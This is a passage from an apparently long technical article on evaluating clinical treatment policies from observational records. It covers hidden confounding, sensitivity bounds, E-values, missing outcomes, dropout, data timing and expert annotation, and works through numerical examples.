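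In the example, a quarter of severe patients received B, so the recorded odds are one to three. With Γ = 1.22, an individual patient's probability of receiving B could be from 0.215 to 0.289, and the weight, its reciprocal, could be from 3.46 to 4.66. In the worst case for the policy, the 50 patients on B who did well had the lowest weight and the 50 who did badly had the highest. The weighted success rate is then 3.46 / (3.46 + 4.66) = 0.426, almost equal to the 0.425 that severe patients achieved under their doctors' choices. A hidden factor that changes the odds of treatment by about 22% could therefore account for the policy's entire gain among severe patients.

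The table repeats the calculation for other limits, on the assumption that nothing is hidden about the mild patients.

| Γ | Severe patients who would do well on B | Policy's overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.042 |
| 1.22 | 43% to 57% | 0.012 to 0.072 |
| 1.5 | 35% to 65% | −0.017 to 0.101 |
| 2 | 26% to 74% | −0.053 to 0.137 |
| 3 | 17% to 83% | −0.091 to 0.175 |

These ranges are slightly too wide. At Γ = 1.22 the worst-case weights add up to 406, but there are only 400 severe patients. If the weights are required to add up to 400, the severe patients' gain cannot vanish until Γ reaches 1.25. Statisticians call bounds sharp when they use all such information and so are no wider than the assumptions require.

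Frailty in the example has a Γ of 3, because frail patients' odds of receiving B were a third of the recorded odds. It only cancelled the severe patients' gain, which the worst case can do at a Γ of 1.22, because Γ limits only the link between the hidden factor and the treatment. In the worst case, the factor also predicts the outcome perfectly, as if doctors had known which patients would do well. Frailty predicts it only roughly, since 45% of robust patients do badly and 30% of frail ones do well. A low threshold therefore means that hidden confounding could explain a result, but a realistic factor would usually need a Γ above the threshold to do so.

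Published values of Γ are not always comparable. Namkoong's group uses an older definition by Rosenbaum, in which Γ limits the odds ratio between any two patients with the same record. Under that definition, frailty has a Γ of 6, and the severe patients' gain can vanish at a Γ of 1.5.

Analysts still have to decide which values are plausible, and they often use the influence of a recorded characteristic as a guide. Severe patients' odds of receiving B were 1.33 times those of mild patients, so on Rosenbaum's definition, to cancel the severe patients' gain, a hidden factor would need more influence on prescribing than severity had. More generally, Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) suggest in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* that in large datasets, hidden confounders are probably less informative than the recorded ones. This is reasonable where the record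 contains most of what doctors look at, but less so for insulin, because a doctor's main reason for prescribing it may be years of failed treatment at another clinic.

Sensitivity analysis can also change what a program recommends. Gutman and colleagues suggest that a program should make no recommendation when the range for a patient includes both benefit and harm, and that evaluators should then count the patient's recorded outcome, assuming the doctor would treat as before. In the group of 1,000, the mild patients' gain from A could be zero only if Γ is at least about 1.35. A program with Γ set at 1.3 would therefore recommend A for mild patients and leave severe patients to their doctors. Its estimated gain would be 0.012. Making no recommendation for severe patients loses nothing if frailty explains B's apparent benefit, but it gives up 30 good outcomes per 1,000 patients if B really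 works.

### Hidden factors over a course of treatment

Confounding accumulates when a hidden factor influences every decision. Namkoong's group demonstrates this with a treatment that does nothing. Half the patients have a hidden trait and do well, and the other half do badly. At each visit, patients with the trait are more likely to be treated, with odds Γ times those of the others. If Γ = 2, 59% of patients treated at a single visit do well, though the true figure under any treatment plan is 50%. The figure rises to 85% among patients treated at all of five visits, and to 98% for twelve visits, the median number of encounters in the New York records. Even with Γ = 1.22, it is 77% for twelve visits. Importance sampling would give these percentages as the value of always treating, however many records were used.

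If a hidden factor can affect every decision, the range for a long course of treatment soon becomes too wide to use. Namkoong and colleagues therefore study cases where it affects only one decision. In their example, antibiotics for sepsis, the decision on arrival may depend on unrecorded illnesses, such as undiagnosed heart failure, while later care follows protocols based on recorded measurements.

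Even with one confounded decision, how the bound is calculated matters. A naive bound divides every weighted good outcome by Γ. In the group of 1,000, that makes the policy's value at worst 0.680/Γ, which falls below the doctors' 0.638 once Γ exceeds 1.07. The paper's bound applies the worst case only to the discrepant patients, so the 434 good outcomes among concordant patients stay fixed and the policy's gain remains until Γ is about 1.55.

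The paper tests both bounds on simulated patients, whose true outcomes are known. In a sepsis simulation lasting up to five steps, two policies differ only in whether they give antibiotics at the start. The simulated clinicians' first decision depended on a hidden factor with Γ = 5. With the paper's bound, the researchers could still conclude that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, but with the naive bound they could do so only up to 1.75. In a simulation of speech therapy for children with autism, with no hidden confounding, the limits were 2.78 and 1.32. When the researchers made the tested policy worse than the alternative and added mild confounding (Γ = 2), the standard estimate ranked it as better. The paper's bound correctly indicated that hidden confounding could explain the apparent advantage.

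These are favourable conditions, because the researchers ensured that the policies overlapped well with the simulated clinicians' choices and kept the treatment courses short. They report that estimation became difficult beyond ten steps. Their method also does not extend easily to two to five confounded decisions. In diabetes care, the doctor talks to the patient at every visit, so it is hard to argue that only one decision depends on something unrecorded.

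Other work allows hidden influence throughout but restricts it in a different way. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, apply the marginal sensitivity model to courses of treatment with no fixed end. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) treats the patient's next state as the outcome and limits how far its probabilities could differ from those in the records. Bruns-Smith and Zhou adapt the backward regressions of fitted Q-evaluation to use a worst-case estimate at each visit. Their approach assumes that the next recorded state depends only on the current recorded state and treatment, even with hidden factors present. This could be true if the hidden factor arises afresh at each visit, such as how ill the patient looked that day, but it is unlikely to be true of lasting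 frailty, because a patient's earlier setbacks would then help predict later ones.

### What an E-value measures

Medical journals often report a simpler measure, the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. It is the smallest strength of association that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an observed effect completely. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

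E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

Among severe patients, 50% did well on B and 40% on A, so the risk ratio is 1.25 and the E-value is 1.81. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole difference if it was at least 1.81 times as common among patients on B and made a good outcome at least 1.81 times as likely. Frailty meets this condition, because robust patients make up 80% of those on B and 40% of those on A, a ratio of 2, and are 1.83 times as likely to do well as frail patients. A factor with one ratio below 1.81 could also be enough if the other ratio were higher, as with 1.5 and 2.5.

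Unlike Γ, the E-value takes into account how strongly the hidden factor affects the outcome, but it doesn't show whether such a factor exists. It is calculated from the risk ratio alone, so two studies with the same risk ratio have the same E-value, even if one adjusted only for age and the other for 200 characteristics. It also doesn't account for other problems, such as missing outcomes.

A large E-value can be falsely reassuring. The 1.22-point advantage of metformin over insulin is about two thirds of the standard deviation of A1c at the discrepant encounters. VanderWeele and Ding's approximate conversion for continuous outcomes gives a risk ratio of about 1.85 and an E-value of about 3.1. A badly failing pancreas could easily be more than three times as common among patients on insulin alone as among patients on metformin alone, and it has a large effect on later A1c, so a hidden factor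 that strong is plausible here, though it would be implausible in many settings.

The 95% interval for the risk ratio of 1.25 runs from about 0.98 to 1.59, so the data are compatible with no effect even without confounding. Researchers are supposed to also report an E-value for the end of the interval closer to 1, and here it would be 1, the lowest possible value. An E-value also describes only one comparison between two treatments, whereas a policy's gain combines many comparisons, each with its own unrecorded reasons for the treatment choice. For a policy, showing how the range for the overall gain widens as Γ increases is more informative.

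### Instruments and proxies

A sensitivity analysis shows how wrong an estimate could be but does not correct it. Correcting it requires more information, which is often easiest to get from the doctors. Gutman and colleagues studied diuretic doses for heart-failure patients with kidney injury. They asked clinicians on the wards what influenced their decisions, then checked that the hospital's system recorded every factor the clinicians named. They argue that the list is manageable because people weigh only a limited number of factors when deciding, but acknowledge that doctors may be unaware of some of what influences them.

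An instrument is something that affects which treatment patients receive and has no other connection with their outcomes. Suppose chance decides which of two doctors sees each severe patient, so that each sees 200 patients with about the same mix of robust and frail. One doctor prescribes B to 40% of them and the other to 10%. Suppose also that 42.5% of all 400 patients do well. If B has no effect, we would expect about that percentage with either doctor. If B raises the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points, we would expect 44% with the first doctor and 41% with the second. Dividing the 3-point difference in outcomes by the 30-point difference in prescribing gives the 10-point effect, even though nobody measured frailty.

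This calculation assumes that patients see one doctor or the other by chance, and that the doctors differ in nothing else that affects outcomes. The second assumption would fail if the doctor who favours the newer drug also followed patients up more closely, and the records might not show this. The calculation also assumes that any patient who would receive B from the more reluctant doctor would receive it from the other. The result then applies only to patients whose drug depends on which doctor they see, about 30% of the severe group here. The policy would give B to the whole severe group, including patients who would not get it from either doctor.

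Instruments also need a lot of data. With 400 severe patients, the 95% interval for the effect of B would extend about 32 percentage points on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to distinguish an effect of 10 points from none. Gutman's group warns that adjusting for an instrument as if it were a confounder can increase both bias and random error.

A proxy is a recorded variable that imperfectly reflects the hidden factor, as haemoglobin can reflect congestion in heart failure. Suppose a nurse records whether each severe patient can walk unaided, and that 80% of robust patients and 20% of frail ones can. Ordinary adjustment for this variable lowers the estimated success rate on B from 50% to 48%, but the true rate is 42.5%. The policy's estimated gain falls only from 0.042 to 0.034. Adjustment removes only part of the bias because some frail patients can walk and some robust ones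 cannot.

A second proxy can correct for the errors in the first. Suppose the record also shows whether patients came to the clinic by public transport, as 70% of robust patients and 30% of frail ones do. On average, 62 of the 100 severe patients on B would have come this way. Of these, 74% can walk unaided and 52.6% do well. Among the other 38, 58% can walk unaided and 45.8% do well. The success rate therefore falls by about 4.2 percentage points for each 10-point fall in the share who can walk unaided. Among all 400 severe patients, that share is 50%, about 8 points lower than in the group of 38. Extending the trend to 50% gives a success rate of 42.5%, which is correct.

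The result depends on strong assumptions about the proxies. The drug must not affect walking ability, and walking ability must not influence the doctor's choice except through frailty. The way patients travel must have no effect of its own on the outcome. The two proxies must also be unrelated given frailty, which may not hold here, since a person who cannot walk unaided is less likely to take a bus. If they are related other than through frailty, the line will have the wrong slope. The calculation also needs far more than 100 patients, because a 7-point difference in success between groups of 62 and 38 could easily arise by chance.

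Similar methods also exist for courses of treatment. *Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders* (2020) estimates the probability of each possible value of a patient's hidden factor and uses these probabilities in the evaluation. Because the estimates may be poor, the paper also tests its estimators with noisy probabilities on small artificial problems where the truth is known.

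### Confounders that researchers have and the bedside does not

Sometimes researchers have recorded a confounder that the policy will not be able to use. A hospital may forbid the policy to use a patient's income, or a test result may arrive too late for the decision. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*. Researchers often delete such variables so that the data match what the policy will have, but this turns a recorded confounder into a hidden one.

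The solution is to let the policy ignore the variable but keep it in the evaluation. The importance weight becomes

w = π(a | x) / b(a | x, u),

where x is what the program will know and u is recorded only in the research data. Suppose that researchers know who is frail, but the program does not. Doctors gave B to 40% of robust patients and 10% of frail ones, so the weights are 2.5 and 10 instead of 4 for everyone. The weighted number of good outcomes among severe patients is then 44 × 2.5 + 6 × 10 = 170, instead of 200, and the policy's estimated gain is 0.012, which is correct. The cost is precision. The effective sample size falls from 426 to about 308, because 20 frail patients on B now represent 200.

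Kim and colleagues combine these weights with an outcome model in a doubly robust estimator, and extend the method to several decisions. In simulations with five decisions and 8,000 patients, the estimator that dropped the variables led to worse policies as the confounding grew stronger, and its 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The new method did almost as well as one that could use all the variables at the bedside.

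Evaluating a policy correctly does not make up for information the policy lacks. In a simulation of Alzheimer's disease, researchers withheld a cognitive test score, the disease subtype and four biomarkers from the policy. Keeping these variables in the research data barely changed which policy the method learned. But giving the policy the subtype raised its value by 6.05 on the simulation's scale, while each of the other variables added practically nothing. An evaluator can therefore use research data to estimate whether a measurement is worth collecting at the bedside.

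Even with the extra variables included, the method still needs overlap and no unmeasured confounding. It would help with insulin only if someone had measured how much insulin each patient's pancreas still produced, or recorded why the doctor stopped relying on tablets.

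## Missing outcomes and mistimed records

The methods described so far rely on patients who received the recommended drug and whose records show how they fared. Many records lack this outcome, and Wang's *Statistical Methods for Missing Data and Composite Outcomes in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the usual causes: patients miss appointments, fail to return or move to another health system.

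An outcome can therefore be missing for two unrelated reasons. If a patient took a sulfonylurea, their A1c on an SGLT2 inhibitor never existed, and no extra testing could have produced it. If a patient took the SGLT2 inhibitor but skipped the follow-up test, the A1c existed, and a blood sample would have revealed it. An analyst has to understand how doctors choose drugs to estimate the first A1c, and who gets tested to estimate the second. A study that adjusts perfectly for prescribing can still produce wrong estimates if it doesn't account for who gets tested.

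### How three studies filled the gaps

In the New York records, 8% of A1c values were missing, along with 13% of the cholesterol and triglyceride values and between 5% and 32% of the kidney measurements. Zheng and colleagues filled each gap with the patient's value from an earlier encounter. Since the policy's reward is the fall in A1c, a repeated value counts as no change, whatever the drug did. If a drug lowers A1c by 1 point and 8% of the results are repeats, the measured average fall will be 0.92. This makes drugs look more alike than they are, which would usually hide part of a policy's gain.

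The error can also favour the policy. An untested patient's A1c may have risen since the last test as the disease progressed, but the record repeats the old, lower value. If doctors test patients on metformin less often than patients on insulin, more of the values that are too low will belong to metformin, which the glucose policy often recommended in place of insulin. The 8% may also understate the problem. Patients averaged about 77 encounters over a median follow-up of 2.6 years, or roughly one every two weeks, and few doctors order an A1c that often. Some of the other 92% may therefore be older results still shown in the record.

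In Boston, Bertsimas and colleagues included only patients with at least three A1c results, and took as the outcome the average of all results from 75 to 200 days after a visit. The delay is sensible because a test two weeks after a new prescription mostly measures the old treatment. But requiring three results excludes people who stop attending. If a drug's side effects drive away the patients it suits least, the remaining patients will make it look better than it is. Patients with mild, stable disease also have fewer tests, and leaving them out makes their drugs look worse than they are.

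The averaging can make a drug that fails early look better than it is. Suppose a patient's A1c is 9.0% on day 80, the doctor adds insulin, and the A1c is 7.6% on day 190. The calculation attributes the average, 8.3%, to the original prescription, although insulin produced the improvement.

Rhee's stroke study used a reward based partly on the change in symptoms over the first 24 hours. About 80% of records lacked the 24-hour score, and Rhee set this part of the reward to zero for those patients. If staff rescored patients without regard to their condition or treatment, the zeros would shrink any difference between treatments to about a fifth of its true size. But staff probably rescore some patients more often than others. Suppose two equally good treatments both have an average reward of −0.10 among rescored patients. If staff rescore 40% of patients on one treatment and 10% on the other,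 the averages become −0.04 and −0.01. The treatment whose patients are rescored less often then seems better by 0.03, more than four times the gain of 0.0069 that Rhee's first policy appeared to achieve.

The main outcome, disability at three months, was available for 90.2% of patients, a high rate for a registry, and the analysis left out the rest. But the estimated gain was so small that if following the policy would have left the missing patients worse off by an average of 0.4 points on the scale from 0 to 6, that would have cancelled the gain among the others.

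### Correcting for unequal measurement

In the group of 1,000, gaps in the record distort the estimate most among the 100 severe patients on drug B, 50 of whom did well, because these 100 represent all 400 severe patients. Suppose half of them attend a northern clinic that measures everyone, and the other half attend a southern clinic that measures only every second patient.

| Clinic | Severe patients on B | Did well | Measured | Measured and did well |
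|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| South | 50 | 20 | 25 | 10 |

Of the 75 measured patients, 40 had good outcomes, a success rate of 0.533. This is too high because the northern clinic, whose patients do better, supplies two thirds of the measurements but only half of the patients. Using 0.533 instead of 0.50 raises the policy's estimated value from 0.680 to 0.693, and its gain over the doctors' 0.638 from 0.042 to 0.055.

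Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by weighting each measured patient by one over the probability of being measured. Northern patients count once and southern patients twice, which gives 30 + 2 × 10 = 50 good outcomes among 100 patients, or 0.50. The correction works because the outcomes are missing at random, meaning that whether an outcome is recorded depends only on other recorded facts, in this case the clinic. Within each clinic, the measured patients are typical of the rest.

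These patients already have an importance weight of 4. If the two clinics prescribe B equally often, the analyst can multiply the two corrections:

w = R × π(A | X) / [ b(A | X) × m(X, A) ].

R is 1 if the record contains the outcome and 0 if not, and m(X, A) is the probability that R is 1 for a patient with characteristics X on treatment A. Northern patients keep a weight of 4, and southern patients have a weight of 8. Only 25 of the 1,000 outcomes are missing, but the effective sample size for the policy's value falls from 426 to about 317.

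An outcome model can make the same correction without weights. A model that includes the clinic predicts a success rate on B of 0.60 in the north and 0.40 in the south, and averaging these over equal numbers of severe patients gives 0.50. A model that omits the clinic predicts 0.533 for everybody. The clinic therefore belongs in X even if it doesn't affect which drug a doctor chooses.

### When the result affects who gets measured

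Now suppose that patients who feel well are more likely to return for their test. Of the 50 severe patients on B who did well, 40 have a recorded outcome, compared with 20 of the 50 who did badly. The measured patients have a success rate of 40/60 = 0.667. The policy's estimated value rises to 0.747, and its gain over the doctors' true value of 0.638 appears to be 0.109, more than two and a half times the real gain. If the analyst also calculates the doctors' value from the incomplete outcomes, that value rises to 0.655 and the apparent gain is 0.092, still more than double the real gain.

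Weighting by clinic, age or severity doesn't help here, because the result determines who returns. The outcomes are missing not at random, also called nonignorable missingness. Researchers can't tell from the recorded data whether this is happening. Sixty recorded outcomes with 40 successes would look the same whether or not the 40 missing patients did just as well. Wang therefore advises researchers to judge this from what they know about the setting, such as who orders tests and why.

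Without any assumption about the missing patients, the success rate on B could be anywhere from 0.40, if all 40 did badly, to 0.80, if all 40 did well. Since these patients count towards the doctors' value as well as the policy's, the gain could be anywhere from 0.012 to 0.132. An analyst can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how strongly the outcome affects whether it is recorded. If patients who do well are k times as likely to have a recorded outcome as patients who do badly, the success rate is (40/k) / (40/k + 20). This gives the naive 0.667 with k = 1, the correct 0.50 with k = 2, and the extremes of 0.40 and 0.80 with k = 3 and k = 0.5. A clinician may be able to judge whether a threefold difference in attendance is believable.

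A better remedy is to find some of the missing patients. Having a nurse phone 20 of the 40, chosen at random, would improve this estimate more than adding another 1,000 records with outcomes missing in the same way. About 5 of the 20 would turn out to have done well, and doubling that gives 10 successes among the missing patients and 50 among all 100.

Where nobody can contact the patients, an analyst may be able to use a shadow variable. This is a recorded characteristic that is related to the outcome, but has no connection with whether the outcome is recorded once the outcome itself is taken into account. Suppose the record shows how every patient was doing at the previous visit. Of the 50 who later did well on B, 40 had a good previous result, as did 15 of the 50 who later did badly. If the previous result affects attendance only through the patient's present condition, the data look like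 this:

| Previous result | All patients | Recorded as doing well | Recorded as doing badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 55 | 32 | 6 |
| Poor | 45 | 8 | 14 |

Let g be the weight for a recorded success and h the weight for a recorded failure. The weighted patients must add up to the known totals, so 32g + 6h = 55 and 8g + 14h = 45. The solution is g = 1.25 and h = 2.5, which gives 50 successes and 50 failures. The analyst has recovered the correct rate without seeing the missing outcomes. But this works only if the assumption about the previous result is right, and the method would give an equally definite answer if it were wrong. For example, the weights would be wrong if patients with a poor previous result were more likely to return because a nurse reminded them.

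### Patients who leave before the end

When a patient leaves partway through treatment, all their later outcomes are usually missing. Statisticians call this dropout, or censoring when the record ends before an event of interest such as death. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects policy evaluation.

They prove that fitting a Q-function to the available encounters still gives a valid evaluation if dropout is missing at random and the usual conditions for such an evaluation hold. If leaving depends only on a patient's history up to that point, the patients who stay are typical of everyone with the same state and treatment, so the regression needs no correction. Importance sampling that adds up each patient's rewards needs a correction because the totals for patients who leave are incomplete. If 10% of patients leave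 after each visit, those who remain after six visits need an extra weight of 1/0.9⁶, or about 1.9, on top of weights that are already large.

The proof no longer applies when patients leave because of what happens next, such as recovery. The correction is again to weight the regression, this time by counting each encounter with a recorded next state 1/(1 − λ) times, where λ is the probability of dropping out. This probability depends on an outcome that is missing for those who left, so estimating it requires a shadow variable. The same weights can be added to fitted Q-evaluation.

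Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated patients followed for ten visits. A typical patient had about a 10% chance of leaving after each visit, and a reward one point higher raised that to about 13%. With 1,000 patients, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.61 on average, about one standard error. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time, down from 90% with 500 patients, because more data narrowed the intervals but left them centred on the wrong value. The weighted estimates were off by about 0.02 or less, and their intervals contained the true value in 93% to 94% of the simulations with 1,000 patients. When dropout depended only on earlier rewards, the uncorrected estimate was as good as the weighted one, as expected from the theory. However, the simulation gave the method a valid shadow variable, which real records may not contain.

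Wang and colleagues then used sepsis records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. About 72% of patients had no complete record of the first 48 hours after the onset of sepsis, mostly because they had left intensive care early. Doctors discharge patients who are recovering, so those who remain are sicker. As the shadow variable, they used the previous score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. This assumes that doctors who know a patient's present level of consciousness ignore the previous one when deciding on discharge, which is doubtful. A doctor may well keep a patient who woke up an hour ago and discharge one who has been alert all day.

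The correction hardly changed the results. It raised the clinicians' estimated value from 2.36 to 2.38 and that of the best learned policy from 5.00 to 5.12, with standard errors of about 0.3 and 0.6. Since nobody knows the true values, Wang and colleagues also took 4,490 complete courses and removed parts of them artificially, making patients with a high consciousness score more likely to leave. The complete courses provide a benchmark:

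| | Complete courses | After dropout, uncorrected | After dropout, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' value | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Deep Q-network | 2.16 | 1.44 | 2.23 |
| Dueling deep Q-network | 2.37 | 1.67 | 2.45 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 2.09 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

Weighting brought every value much closer to the benchmark, but it did not do the same for the policies' gains over the clinicians, which matter more for deciding whether to adopt a policy. The deep Q-network's gain was 1.09 with complete courses, 0.93 after uncorrected dropout and 1.24 after weighting. For the other two policies, the uncorrected gains were 0.11 to 0.13 too low and the weighted gains about 0.15 to 0.17 too high. Dropout had lowered all the values by similar amounts, so most of the error cancelled in the uncorrected gains. The standard errors are large and this is a single dataset, so the pattern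 may be chance, but it is a reason to check how a correction affects the gain as well as the value.

It is also unclear whether the missing part of a recovered patient's course should be filled in. Wang and colleagues estimate the value a policy would have if no course were cut short. For a patient who has gone home, that value includes rewards for decisions about intravenous fluids that nobody would make. Using an outcome that exists for every patient, such as whether the patient survives 90 days, avoids the question.

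Death raises a harder version of this problem, because a dead patient has no A1c or quality of life to estimate. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients survive on an older drug, with an average A1c of 7.5%. A new drug would leave their A1c unchanged and also save ten sicker patients, whose A1c would average 9.0%. The average among survivors would be 7.67%, so the new drug would look worse although it harmed nobody. Chu, in *Advances in Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2024), proposes evaluating policies on the patients who would survive under either treatment, here the original 80. Nobody can identify these patients individually, so the estimate rests on a further assumption called principal ignorability. The estimate also omits the ten lives saved, which an evaluation would have to report separately.

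### Measurements and treatments in the wrong order

Even a complete record can mislead if it shows events in the wrong order. Intensive-care staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most reinforcement-learning methods expect decisions at regular intervals. Researchers therefore divide each stay into blocks of, say, four hours and average the data in each. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 43 used data processed this way. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated irregular visits as evenly spaced, and only one modelled the irregular timing.

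If the state and the treatment come from the same block, the state can include measurements taken after the treatment. Suppose a nurse raises a patient's insulin at 14:05 and measures a lower glucose at 14:50. The average glucose for that hour already reflects the insulin, so the program appears to choose the dose using information about its effect. Tang, Yao and colleagues study how such misalignment affects reinforcement learning for sepsis in *Off by a beat* (2026). The usual remedy is to take the state from the block before the treatment, but this can reverse cause and effect. Suppose glucose is normal from 13:00 to 14:00 but high at 14:10, and the nurse raises the insulin at 14:24. The state includes only the normal readings, and the high reading counts as an outcome. The data then appear to show that a patient with normal glucose was given insulin and that their glucose rose afterward.

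Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the same database, using 19,449 episodes of continuous insulin treatment in 12,238 patients. In 39,342 cases, a high glucose reading preceded an increase in insulin by a median of 14 minutes. In another 2,049, a low reading preceded a reduction or a stop by a median of 8 minutes. With one-hour blocks, more than 70% of these pairs appeared in the wrong order, and wider blocks reversed more. This is expected because two events 14 minutes apart fall within the same clock hour about 77% of the time, and within the same four-hour block about 94% of the time.

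Averaging also hides events. A dangerously low glucose of 3.2 mmol/L and a reading of 9.0 in the same block average 6.1, which is normal. If a nurse changes the insulin rate from 2 units an hour to 6 halfway through a block, the data will show a rate of 4. An evaluator who uses these data would estimate the effect of treatments that patients never received.

To test whether this matters for learned policies, Frost's group used a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal tests. They used 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, with 18 for training, 6 for choosing between versions and 6 for testing. Each simulated course lasted up to 48 hours. A competent but imperfect program made the clinician's decisions at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers trained policies by three methods on the original data and on three versions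 rearranged to have a decision every 10 minutes, every two hours or every four hours. They repeated each training run 50 times.

Policies trained on data with the original timing did best on the simulated patients. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician, and some did up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original data. Fitted Q-evaluation using data in two- or four-hour blocks predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the policies achieved. With the original timing, its predictions were reasonably accurate. The policy and the evaluation had learned the same false relationships from the distorted data, much as they would with a hidden confounder.

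The 10-minute version produced accurate evaluations but weaker policies. It repeated each dose every 10 minutes until the clinician's next decision, as though the clinician had chosen the dose again each time. A policy trained on it is optimized as if every dose could be changed after 10 minutes, so it may choose one that is safe for 10 minutes but not for two hours.

These effects may differ in size in real hospitals. Frost and colleagues point out that their simulator records few facts about each patient, so averaging may destroy a larger share of the information than it would in a full record. The simulation also spaced decisions at random, whereas real clinicians return sooner to patients who worry them. Real timing therefore contains information about the patient, and blocks would erase that too.

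The alternative is to keep the real intervals. In a semi-Markov model, the time until the next decision, Δ, is part of the data, and the target in fitted Q-evaluation becomes

r + γ^Δ Q̂(s′, π(s′)),

where r now includes all the rewards, suitably discounted, that accrue before the next decision. With a discount factor of 0.99 a week, the value of the next state counts for 98% if the patient returns after two weeks and 77% if the patient returns after six months. A method that treats both visits as one step would count them equally. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) shows how to convert standard learning methods to this form and applies them to warfarin, an anticoagulant whose dose doctors adjust at irregular intervals. Of its three converted methods, the one that keeps close to the treatments in the data coped best with small or noisy datasets.

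Even when an evaluation keeps the intervals between visits, those intervals reflect when clinicians chose to see patients under the treatments they had prescribed. A patient whose A1c stays high on a sulfonylurea might return after six weeks, while the same patient on a better drug might return after six months. An evaluation that uses only the recorded intervals has to assume that patients treated under the policy would return on the same schedule as similar patients in the records.

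### What a data release must keep

Hospitals that share records usually remove or blur details to protect patients, and this can make a policy impossible to evaluate. If a hospital released the 1,000 records with the drug and outcome but without severity, they would show that 504 of the 780 patients on A did well, and 134 of the 220 on B. Even an analyst who knew that 600 patients were mild, and how often doctors gave each drug at each level of severity, could only place the policy's value between 0.31 and 1. The successes on A might belong mostly to mild patients or mostly to severe ones.

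Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* that a release can support an exact evaluation, whatever the outcomes are, only if patients whose released records are identical also have the same importance weight for each treatment. In the example, mild and severe patients have different weights, so a release that merges them fails this condition. But the hospital could remove age, sex and everything else that doesn't change the weights, and the analyst would still get 0.680.

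The minimum detail a release needs therefore depends on the policy. If someone later proposed giving B only to severe patients over 70, nobody could evaluate that policy from a release without age. The hospital also has to know or estimate the doctors' probabilities before it removes anything. With only the minimum detail, outsiders could not check whether the weights balance other characteristics or whether the hospital overlooked a confounder.

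Some kinds of added detail are more useful than others. Lee and colleagues tested several ways of adding up to 64 categories to coarse records, using data on which videos people watched to the end. Categories based on the policies' own choices narrowed the range of possible differences between policies by a median of 93%. Categories based on general user features, or assigned at random, narrowed it by 26% to 30%.

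Imprecise times can cause the same loss. HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk, and a later version of the study used a rule that depended on whether a person had taken fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. Lee and colleagues took 6,590 moments with minute-by-minute step counts and grouped the counts into longer intervals. With five-minute totals, they could not tell whether the person was below the threshold at about 7% of these moments. With 30-minute totals, the share was typically 49%. Adding just the total for the previous 40 minutes let them tell in every case.

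A diabetes study like Boston's needs accurate intervals between visits, prescriptions and tests. Moving all of a patient's dates by the same number of days hides when the patient was treated and keeps every interval intact, but replacing each date with its month loses those intervals. A visit on 1 March and a test on 31 May are 91 days apart, while a visit on 31 March and a test on 1 May are 31 days apart. Both pairs would appear as March and May, but only the test after 91 days falls within Boston's window of 75 to 200 days.

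## Annotation, simulation and trials as evidence from outside the records

The methods described so far all use other patients' records to estimate how a patient would have fared under a treatment they did not receive. None can make up for having too few patients who received a treatment, or for missing information about why clinicians chose it. Evaluators have therefore looked for evidence outside the records by asking experts about individual patients, testing their estimators on simulated patients whose true outcomes they know, or assigning treatments at random in a trial.

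### Expert opinions as extra data

A counterfactual annotation is an estimate, usually from an expert, of what would have happened under a treatment the patient did not receive. For example, a doctor might read a patient's chart and judge that the patient would have had a 30% chance of doing well on drug B. Tang and Wiens (2023) combine such judgements with importance sampling in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*.

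Adding each annotation to the data as if it were another patient gives the wrong answer. In the group of 1,000, suppose experts annotate the 300 severe patients who took drug A, and correctly expect half of them to do well on B. The dataset now has 1,300 records, 700 of them severe. Importance sampling then estimates that 480 of the 600 mild patients and 350 of the 700 severe ones would do well under the policy, a value of 830/1,300 = 0.638. That equals the doctors' value, so the estimate misses the policy's gain of 0.042 even though every annotation was right. The error arises because the annotations made severe patients 54% of the data, when they are 40% of the group.

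Tang and Wiens keep the mix of patients unchanged by giving each patient a total weight of 1 and dividing it between the recorded outcome and the annotation. Suppose the split is equal for each of the 300 annotated patients. Among severe patients, the share of the weight that carries information about B is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. Dividing by this share gives each recorded outcome on B a weight of 1/0.625 = 1.6 and each annotation a weight of 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The severe patients contribute 50 × 1.6 + 150 × 0.8 = 200 good outcomes, which is correct. The effective sample size for the policy's value rises from 426 to about 835, because the 100 severe patients on B no longer have to represent all 400 severe patients.

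If experts annotate every patient and the weights are equal, the estimate is the average of the recorded outcomes for concordant patients and the annotations for discrepant ones. Here the total is 434 recorded successes plus 96 and 150 expected ones, or 680. The estimated gain comes entirely from the annotations, so errors in them carry over into it. If the experts overestimate B's success rate by 0.10 for the 300 severe discrepant patients, the estimated gain rises from 0.042 to 0.072.

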